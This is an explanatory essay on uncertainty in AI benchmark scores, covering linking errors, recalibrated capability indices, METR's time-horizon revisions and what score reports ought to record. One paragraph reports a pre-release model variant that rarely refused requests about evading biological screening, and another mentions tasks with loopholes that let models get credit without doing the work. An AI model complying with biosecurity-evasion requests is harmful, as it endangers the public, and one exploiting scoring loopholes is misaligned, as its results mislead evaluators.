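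Monseur and Berezner reported in 2007 that the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), which runs the TIMSS tests of mathematics and science, left out the linking error. TIMSS had found a significant rise of nine points in Cyprus between 1995 and 1999, followed by a significant fall of 17 points by 2003. Of about 20 countries with results for all three years, only Cyprus showed such a reversal. Monseur and Berezner thought the choice of common items could have caused it, but so could a real change or a disruption to the tests, such as a strike.

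The linking error can arguably be left out when two tests have all their items in common. In 2001, the IEA repeated a 1991 reading test with the same items, so the choice of common items added no uncertainty. Monseur and Berezner reply that people want to know about reading in general, and another set of items might have shown a different trend. Whether to include the error depends on the claim, as it does for a single score on a fixed benchmark. An evaluator who claims only that A beats B on these 200 items can leave it out.

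A single linking error may not suit every country or model. In a reanalysis of the repeated reading test, Monseur and two other researchers found that the error differed substantially between countries and tended to be larger where scores had changed more. The analysis covered only eight countries. If AI benchmarks behave the same way, a single published figure would be least adequate for the models that improved the most.

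### Norms that move

An IQ score depends on a reference group. Publishers give a new edition of a test to a representative sample of people and set the sample's average at 100. During much of the twentieth century, average performance in the United States rose by about three IQ points a decade, a trend called the *Flynn effect*. Someone who would score 100 against current norms would therefore score about 106 against norms 20 years old. Two equally able people tested in the same week could score about six points apart just because one of the tests had older norms.

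Subtracting three points per decade is only a rough correction, since the rate has varied between countries, periods and types of test. The reliable solution is to give both people the same edition.

A scale that takes its norms from a group of AI models would go out of date much faster, because the group improves every few months. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, call such a reference point "very volatile" and propose using the world's human population instead. The level of an item on their scale is

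level = −log_B(share of people who would solve it)

where B is a base that they estimate for each ability. If B is 10, an item that 10% of people would solve is at level 1, and an item that 1% would solve is at level 2.

No test has results from a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues therefore start from the results of particular groups, such as the students in PISA, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, which adds another uncertain conversion. Human norms also need a date because of the Flynn effect, but they change slowly enough for a ten-year-old set to be useful, whereas an AI leaderboard of that age would contain none of today's models.

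### Two indices called ECI

In April 2026, Anthropic reported ECI scores for its model Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, using Epoch AI's method on a different set of data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of that part of the card, describes a fit to data on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Anthropic combined these with Epoch's public data, but few models and evaluations connected the two sets, so its scores are on a different scale from Epoch's public ones and are not directly comparable with them.

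The shared name was likely to confuse readers. The day after the system card appeared, Anthropic changed the wording to distinguish its "internal fork of ECI" from the public leaderboard.

Anthropic mainly used the index to check whether progress was speeding up. It split the trend at an earlier model, fitted a straight line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one:

| Trend split at | ECI points a year before | ECI points a year after | Ratio |
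|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

These ratios can be meaningful without a link to the public index. Moving the zero point of a scale doesn't affect its slopes, and changing the size of a point multiplies both slopes by the same number, which cancels out in the ratio. But the ratios depend on where the trend is split. The title of *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits the ratio of 4.28, since two months at that pace would equal 8.6 months at the old one. With either of the other splits, two months would equal about four. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

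Properly linking Anthropic's figures to Epoch's public trend would require the values of the same models on both indices, including some near the top. Epoch's trend sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in 2024. Anthropic's was 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 afterward. Joined together, the trends seem to show the pace nearly doubling twice. The matching rates of 15.5 may mean that a point is about the same size on both scales, which is plausible because they share some data. But different models on scales with different units can also produce similar slopes.

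Training loss raises a similar problem. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so a laboratory that uses more predictable text will report lower losses even if its models are no better. If the choice of text changes every model's loss by the same amount, readers can compare how fast two laboratories are improving but cannot tell which is ahead. If the laboratories divide text into tokens differently and report the loss per token, their units differ, and readers cannot compare the rates either.

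PISA leaves the linking error out of results that a shift of the whole scale would not affect, such as the gap between girls' and boys' scores. The equivalent for AI is the gap between two models' scores on the same calibration. That gap can safely be compared with one from another calibration only if the size of a point has stayed the same. The size of a point changed when version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index replaced version 4.3.

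### Stable ranks on an unstable scale

After a recalibration, maintainers often reassure readers that the ranking has hardly changed. That says little about distances. Consider three models on two versions of a scale:

| Model | Old calibration | New calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 | 100 | 100 |
| Released in 2025 | 110 | 120 |
| Released in 2026 | 130 | 130 |

The rankings are identical on both calibrations, but progress doubled from 10 points to 20 on the old one and halved from 20 points to 10 on the new one.

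In an audit, Zhu looked for benchmarks on which models released in some years scored higher or lower than their overall capability would predict, a pattern that training on leaked items can produce. Zhu could test nine of the ten anchors, and six showed the pattern. This doesn't prove that the six benchmarks had leaked, because models from different years also differ in other ways. Comparing models released before and after each benchmark would be a more direct test, but seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly all the models.

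Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchor benchmarks. The old and new rankings of 496 models had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so by the usual standard the suspect benchmarks made no difference.

They made a large difference to the price index in some of the calculations. The index credits a new model with a price cut if it costs the same as a less capable one, and the size of the cut depends on how much extra buyers normally pay for extra capability. Without the six anchors, the estimated premium for the same increase in capability fell by about half. The effect on the index depended on how Zhu handled the uncertainty in each model's capability:

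| Treatment of capability | Annual fall, all anchors | Annual fall, six removed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Twenty plausible values for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

The figures are in log points. In the first row, the yearly price decline shrinks from 59% to 32%. A third treatment, which moves uncertain estimates towards the average, gave a difference of 0.40 log points, also clearly above zero. But with the plausible values, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that these six benchmarks distorted the price index is therefore mixed. Either way, a high rank correlation doesn't limit how much the distances between scores can change.

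A better check is to plot the same models' scores under both calibrations. If the points lie close to a straight line, its slope converts units on one scale to units on the other, and the scatter around it indicates the linking error. If the points follow a curve, no single conversion will work, and claims about the speed of progress may depend on which calibration the analyst uses.

The ECI's autumn revision appears to fail this check. Its two anchors have the same values under both methods, so the only linear conversion that fits them would leave every score unchanged. But the three models from 2023 fell by 10 to 17 points.

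## What happened when METR changed its time-horizon tests?

METR has changed its time-horizon measurements three times since it introduced them in March 2025. In January 2026 it replaced the harness and many of the tasks, in March it corrected the statistical fit, and in November it brought in much longer tasks. The January change is unusually easy to study because METR published old and new values for the same models.

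### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take about 30 hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. METR's researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no successful timed attempt.

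Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of human time:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of about 1, so the curve predicts success on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

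The time horizon, unlike the ECI, bases task difficulty on how long humans take, which gives it a unit people understand. But any error in those human times affects the horizons.

A model's chance of success on an individual task can be far from 50%, even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. METR reports on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

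METR calculates its 95% intervals with a bootstrap that draws families of similar tasks (such as crosswords of different sizes), then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, and refits the curve each time. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of four tasks counts twice as much as a family of one, instead of four times as much.

The intervals are wide because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI models. But all the models face the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise every horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with an interval of 171 to 249 days.

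### From TH1 to TH1.1

The original estimates are now known as TH1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, introduced TH1.1:

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Harness | Vivaria, built by METR | Inspect, built by AISI |
| Models with estimates | 33 | 14 |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving 102 of the original 170 unchanged. Most of the tasks it revised or removed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model get credit without doing the work.

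The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

METR did not re-estimate the other 19 models. Developers had withdrawn some of them, some needed major changes to their scaffold, and others had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

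For seven models with both values, the 50% horizons in minutes are:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days under TH1 to 131 under TH1.1, which raised the horizon's annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A doubling time that is 21% shorter means 26% more doublings a year, though METR describes the change as 20% faster progress.

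### Mixing the two versions

Suppose someone wants to know how far Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead of GPT-5. Dividing one horizon by the other gives four possible answers:

| | GPT-5 under TH1 (138 minutes) | GPT-5 under TH1.1 (214 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.5 under TH1 (289 minutes)** | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| **Opus 4.5 under TH1.1 (320 minutes)** | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Only the ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 are based on the same calibration for both models. A reader who noted GPT-5's horizon in 2025 and looked up Opus 4.5's in February 2026 would get a ratio of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. The TH1.1 values show only 0.6 doublings, so mixing the calibrations would double the apparent progress between the two models.

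In August 2026, METR's results page presented TH1.1 as the current version, but its FAQ still gave GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure matches the TH1 value and is more than an hour below the TH1.1 value.

Models with both TH1 and TH1.1 values can be anchors for converting other models' scores. In the table, the values for the five models from 2025 rose by 23% on average (again on a logarithmic scale). Grok 4 had only a TH1 value in January, of 109 minutes, and a 23% rise gives an estimated TH1.1 value of 134 minutes. The five rises ranged from 7% to 55%, which implies a linking error of about 18%. This conversion would be badly wrong for a model from 2023, because the values for both versions of GPT-4 fell.

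### Was it the tasks or the harness?

METR changed the tasks and the harness in the same release, but it also made bridging runs that help to separate the two effects. It ran five models on the old tasks under both harnesses, and three of them on the new tasks under both. The horizons for o3, in minutes, were:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vivaria** | 94 | 116 |
| **Inspect** | 78 | 119 |

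The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Most of the change in o3's horizon therefore came from the new tasks.

Across all five models, moving the old tasks to Inspect lowered the horizon by only 6% on average. Individual changes ranged from a 35% fall for GPT-4o to a 34% rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chance in the new runs probably explains much of that spread, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria when METR compared results task by task. METR attributes a relatively small share of the revision to the harness. That seems right for the models as a group, but a new harness and new runs can together change a single model's horizon by about a third.

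METR ran GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks under the old harness because OpenAI was about to withdraw the model. The 35% fall in its horizon therefore can't come from the switch to Inspect. This exception also means that the label "TH1.1" covers results from both harnesses.

METR had no TH1.1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it built a *stitched* trend from their TH1 values and the TH1.1 values of later models. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both the TH1 trend and the stitched one. (The TH1 figure had already fallen from 212 days as METR added newer models.)

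This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two trends share their earliest points, and points at the end of a line strongly influence its slope. The stitching is still defensible for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both models failed every task that takes people more than a minute, and both versions have 66 tasks in the group designed for such short work. The change in the later part of the trend shows the effect of the new tasks more clearly.

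### A result inside the interval can still be a real change

The TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days is within the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days, but this does not necessarily mean that the two versions agree. METR points out that its intervals describe how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1 and TH1.1 share most of their tasks.

Two test suites that share tasks should give closer results than two separate suites, because the sampling error from the shared tasks partly cancels when the results are compared. The same happens when evaluators compare two models on the same items.

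A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The intervals imply standard errors of about 21 days for the TH1 doubling time and 14 days for the TH1.1 one. If the doubling time behaves like an average over tasks, the significance of the 34-day change depends on how many tasks the suites share:

| Tasks treated as shared | Standard error of the change | Size of the change in standard errors |
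|---|---|---|
| None | 25 days | 1.4 |
| The 102 unchanged tasks | 18 days | 1.9 |
| All 155 tasks that METR kept | 13 days | 2.6 |

The runs were new and the two trends used slightly different sets of models, so these figures are only approximate. But chance is a much less convincing explanation for the change than it would seem from the published interval. One of the individual horizons, GPT-4 1106's, is now 3.6 minutes, which is outside its TH1 interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

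METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. It accepts this to get a better set of tasks.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, says the update confirms that AI progress has sped up, though it allows that METR's choice of tasks could be responsible. Comparing periods within one version gives better evidence of a speed-up. Under TH1, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. Under TH1.1, the figures were 131 and 89 days. Both versions show faster growth in the later period, though at different rates.

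### A correction on unchanged data

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on February 20, 2026, with a 50% time horizon of 14.5 hours. Two weeks later, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the horizon as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's update log lists only one change between those dates, the correction of a "regularization mistake" on March 3.

*Regularisation* adds a penalty to a statistical fit to discourage extreme values. METR's penalty grew with the square of the slope β, which made every curve a little flatter than the data supported. A strong model solves most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve. If that part is too flat, the curve reaches 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the model's time horizon.

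Alexander Barry describes the correction in a METR research note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's corrected horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, 17% lower than before, so the correction is large enough to explain the whole change.

A steeper curve should lower the 50% horizon and raise the 80% horizon, bringing them closer together. Consistent with this, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell and its 80% horizon rose from 63 minutes to about 70. Together, these changes imply that the slope of its curve increased from 0.53 to 0.60.

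Opus 4.6 therefore has two published horizons from the same task runs, both labeled TH1.1. Readers need the date of the fit to tell them apart.

The correction was small compared with the uncertainty. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, because no results at that length constrain the curve. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizon of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It counts only five tasks of that length among the 228.

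### Other defensible choices

Barry also tested how much Opus 4.6's horizon depends on choices that are not mistakes:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected fit | 12.0 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

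The second row is strange because improving the model's record lowers its horizon by a quarter. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve would assign such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry tried several curves that are less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

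The fall on private tasks may reflect contamination, since the problem statements and solutions of 34 tasks are public. When Barry removed these tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all of this fall came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 solved one of the five every time, though Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well at this type of work in other tests. The more likely explanation is that a handful of long tasks can greatly affect a leading model's horizon.

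Noise in the task lengths is harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which would make the strongest models' horizons too long.

To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. This gave the 7.6-hour figure, but the method is very imprecise. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

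METR concludes that results generally stay within the published intervals under reasonable choices, and that the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. Each change in the table, applied alone, keeps the estimate inside Opus 4.6's interval. Two changes together bring it to the lower end of the interval, or slightly below with some of the alternative curves. Since most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, widening the interval equally in both directions would describe the error poorly.

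The same changes usually have less effect on older models. Lowering only the latest points would make the trend less steep, so the choice of analysis could also affect estimates of how fast progress has been since 2024.

### Two independent reanalyses

In METR's curve, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, test this assumption with the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replace the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a *spline*, a curve made of joined pieces. All the models share the same spline, which can bend but never goes down.

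The fitted spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task is therefore barely harder for an AI model than a 3-minute one. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes represents much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their spline method five times, each time fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the remaining fifth. They compared it with a version of METR's method that uses one slope for all models, which Barry had found to predict unseen tasks better than separate slopes. The spline did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the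 strongest models.

Both of GPT-4 1106's published horizons, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes, are in the flat region, where the number of minutes is a poor indicator of which tasks a model can do.

Nguyen and Fithian also used item response theory to estimate each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the spline-based horizons did. METR's figures may therefore work better as measures of ability than as literal task lengths. The paper doesn't challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart.

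The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examines the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. METR's fit treats these times as exact, even if they come from one person's attempt or a researcher's estimate. The reanalysis carried their uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend. The horizons' intervals became 14% wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

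The horizons themselves were less stable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be multiplied or divided by 2.3. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, so if one person finishes in two hours and another gives up after six, the task counts as two hours long. Counting the failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction for noise lowers them.

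The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend up or down without changing its slope. Such an error does change the date when the trend reaches a given length. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts that date by about five months at the TH1.1 rate.

An error that grows with task length could change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have used stronger people for harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

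Both reanalyses change how the human times enter the calculation but keep METR's tasks. When METR replaced and added tasks in January, the doubling time changed by 21%, more than in any of ErnestScribbler's variations. The trend therefore appears to depend more on which tasks METR includes than on the uncertainty in how long people take to do them.

### Longer tasks and a new calibration

By mid-2026, TH1.1 had become too easy for the leading models. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update to METR's time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite.

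Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Whether that is faster than before depends on the earlier figure used for comparison:

| Calibration and models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| TH1, 2019 to early 2025 | 7.0 months | 3.3-fold |
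| TH1, since 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.6-fold |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| TH1, since 2024 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The pace is almost twice as fast as the original paper's headline figure. It is slightly faster than TH1.1's pace since 2023 and slower than TH1.1's pace since 2024. Both news reports say that METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but the chart published in March 2025 showed a doubling every seven months. Four months is close to the later TH1.1 figure.

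Comparing just two models is no safer a way to measure progress. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra is 1.7 doublings ahead of Opus 4.6's corrected TH1.1 horizon of 12 hours, 1.5 ahead of the uncorrected 14.5 hours, and 2.4 ahead of the noise-adjusted 7.6 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the lead is between five and nine months of progress, depending on which Opus 4.6 value the reader uses.

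The same problem affects any trend that combines old horizons for earlier models with new ones for later models. If the new tasks gave every model a horizon 30% shorter than the old ones, the combined trend would understate progress by about half a doubling, or nearly two months. Such a shift is plausible when a suite becomes more open-ended. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", which includes unclear goals and poor feedback. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the models' average success rate by about eight percentage points.

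The relation between task length and difficulty may also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve beyond 30 hours could be unusually flat or steep, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal this. Cotra gives a reason to expect some change. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually can be. The time one person would need for the whole project may therefore be a poor guide to how hard its parts are.

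## What should a report of a score state?

Claude Opus 4.6 has two TH1.1 time horizons, and readers can tell them apart only by the date of the fit. Stating that date takes a few words, as does stating most of the other details needed for a later comparison.

### A minimal record

The table below is an invented record for model A, which got 146 of 200 items right.

| Field | Entry for model A | What a later reader can do with it |
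|---|---|---|
| Score | 73.0% (146 of 200), first attempt only | Recalculate the error bar by another method |
| Standard error | 3.1 points | Test the gap to a score published elsewhere |
| 95% interval and method | 66.5% to 78.7%, Wilson | Compare the score with a threshold |
| Items and runs | 200 unrelated items, one run each | Work out how small a gap the test could detect |
| What the error bar covers | Choice of items and variation between runs, but not the prompt, scaffold or grader | Judge which claims the error bar supports |
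| Model and settings | Snapshot of September 1, high effort, production safeguards on | Test the same system again |
| Test date | September 14, 2026 | Check for later updates to the model |
| Items and answer key | Version 2.1.0, August 2026 | See whether a correction or leak affects the score |
| Harness | Version 1.4, one hour and 2 million tokens per item | Rule out a change in tools or limits |
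| Grader | Test scripts, version 2.1.0 | Rule out a change of grader, or regrade stored answers |
| Fitted scale | 148 (90% interval 143 to 155), fit of October 1, 2026, with model X fixed at 100 and model Y at 150 | Compare values from the same fit, or link them to another |

If the grader were an AI model, the record would also need to include the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the items came in groups, it would need to include the number of groups.

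Suppose another laboratory tests model C in December with the same versions and reports 80%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.2 points for the seven-point gap, which is then not significant. But both models took the same items, and Miller gives a formula for the paired standard error that needs only the two published standard errors and the correlation r between the models' item scores:

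SE(gap) = √( SE_A² + SE_C² − 2r × SE_A × SE_C )

On popular benchmarks, Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models. The gap is 2.0 standard errors at a correlation of 0.3 and 3.0 at 0.7. C is therefore probably ahead, and the reader can work this out without seeing the test items. If the December test had used version 1.5 of the harness, the calculation would compare two harnesses as well as two models.

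The model's settings can affect a score more than anything else in the record. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model, which shared a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) but had different safeguards. With the system-level filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. A refusal rate labelled only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have been close to 0% or exactly 100%.

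Test dates and publication dates can be weeks apart. On November 9, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated that the observations dated from September 23. It also identified the snapshot it had tested and disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text.

A report should also state its own version. Two days after publishing its June system card, Anthropic corrected the effort level for Claude Fable 5's best result on the Vending-Bench test from "max" to "high". Anyone who had copied the setting from the first version would have tried to reproduce the result at the wrong effort level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a public change log.

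A report should now identify a fitted scale by more than its name. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's version. Including Epoch AI's own index, three scales have almost the same name. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had a value of 161.98 on Anthropic's scale, and the older Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 on Epoch AI's. These values don't show which model is better because they are on different scales.

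### Standard errors or intervals?

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, as other sciences do, along with the number of items and clusters. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo agrees that developers should report standard errors but argues that charts should show 95% confidence intervals.

On a chart, a bar of one standard error either way covers the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers treat it as nearly certain to do so. They also tend to assume that two models differ if their bars don't overlap. If two bars of one standard error just touch, and the scores are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If two 95% intervals just touch, the figure is about 0.6%. A reader who relies on overlap will therefore make far fewer false claims with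 95% intervals, but will also miss some real differences.

Intervals can also be lopsided, which can't be shown with a standard error alone. Anthropic reported the Mythos 5.1 score of 161.98 with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00, which extends 3.8 points below the score and 7.0 points above it. A reader who converted the interval's width into a standard error would get 2.8 points. The symmetrical 95% interval based on that figure, 156.6 to 167.4, would be too low at both ends.

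Standard errors are useful to report because later readers can combine them. The formulas for a gap between two models, an average over several tests and a comparison with linking error all require them. A reader can recover a standard error from a symmetrical 95% interval by dividing its width by 3.92, but only if the report states the 95% level.

There is little reason to choose between a standard error and a confidence interval, since a table has room for both and a chart can show the interval. The interval is the safer default when a score is near 0% or 100%, or comes from a fitted scale. For a simple right-or-wrong test with independent items and one run each, readers can calculate either from the number of correct answers and the number of items.

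A report should state what its error bars represent. For example, Anthropic's September card reports, without labelling the error bar, that Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 19.09% (± 0.92, n=5) of the tasks in the Legal Agent Benchmark, a test from the legal AI company Harvey. If the 0.92 is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from 17.3% to 20.9%. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the interval runs from 18.2% to 20.0%. Either reading is plausible for 1,235 tasks with five runs each.

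Arawjo also questions drawing uncertainty as an error bar, because readers treat the bar as if it contained every possible value and no others. In experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), people drew more accurate conclusions from charts whose colour faded beyond the 95% interval. Arawjo proposes a version for AI benchmarks that fades through the 99% and 99.9% intervals.

### What developers report now

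Few benchmark papers test whether their results could be due to chance. Arawjo cites a count of 445 papers, of which only 16% used any statistical test.

The developers' own reports are uneven, even within one document. Anthropic's September card opens its chapter on capabilities with a table of 13 tests. None of the scores has an error bar, and only four of the tests have a version number in their names (six, if ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 count as versions). The detailed sections give more:

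| Test | Uncertainty | Version information |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Standard error of 1.6 to 2 points | In the name |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points | In the name |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | ± 0.92, unlabelled | Excluded tasks and grading changes described |
| Chartography and GDP.pdf | 95% intervals on charts | No version number |
| OSWorld 2.0 | None in the text | August 2026 task release |
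| CursorBench 3.2.0 | None in the text | In the name, with a warning about older versions |
| SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal | None in the text | No version number |

The standard errors in the first two rows probably don't cover the same sources of uncertainty. Anthropic notes that the error on the science test is about twice as large despite similar numbers of trials. It explains that on two-thirds of the science tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks.

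But the figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, 1.9 points for 660 trials and 1.6 for 990, match what the binomial formula gives if every trial counts as a separate item. The test has only 66 tasks, so an error that small would be correct for a claim about new tasks only if a model had the same chance of success on all 66. If half the variance in single trials came from differences between tasks, the standard error for Fable 5.1 would be about 4.5 points, similar to the one on the science test. A report could make this clear by briefly stating what each error bar covers.

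The same card is better at recording changes to the tests. Anthropic updated the software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, and gave two models' scores under both versions:

| | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The two models' order reversed, though Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and all four scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.221. But without the note, a reader who took one model's score from an old card and the other's from the new one could find either a tie at 0.59 or a gap of 0.01.

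For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic reran two older models on the August tasks and said that the new results replace those in its previous card. On DRACO, a test of research reports, it had to change the grader because the original, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available. It warned that the choice of grader can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points.

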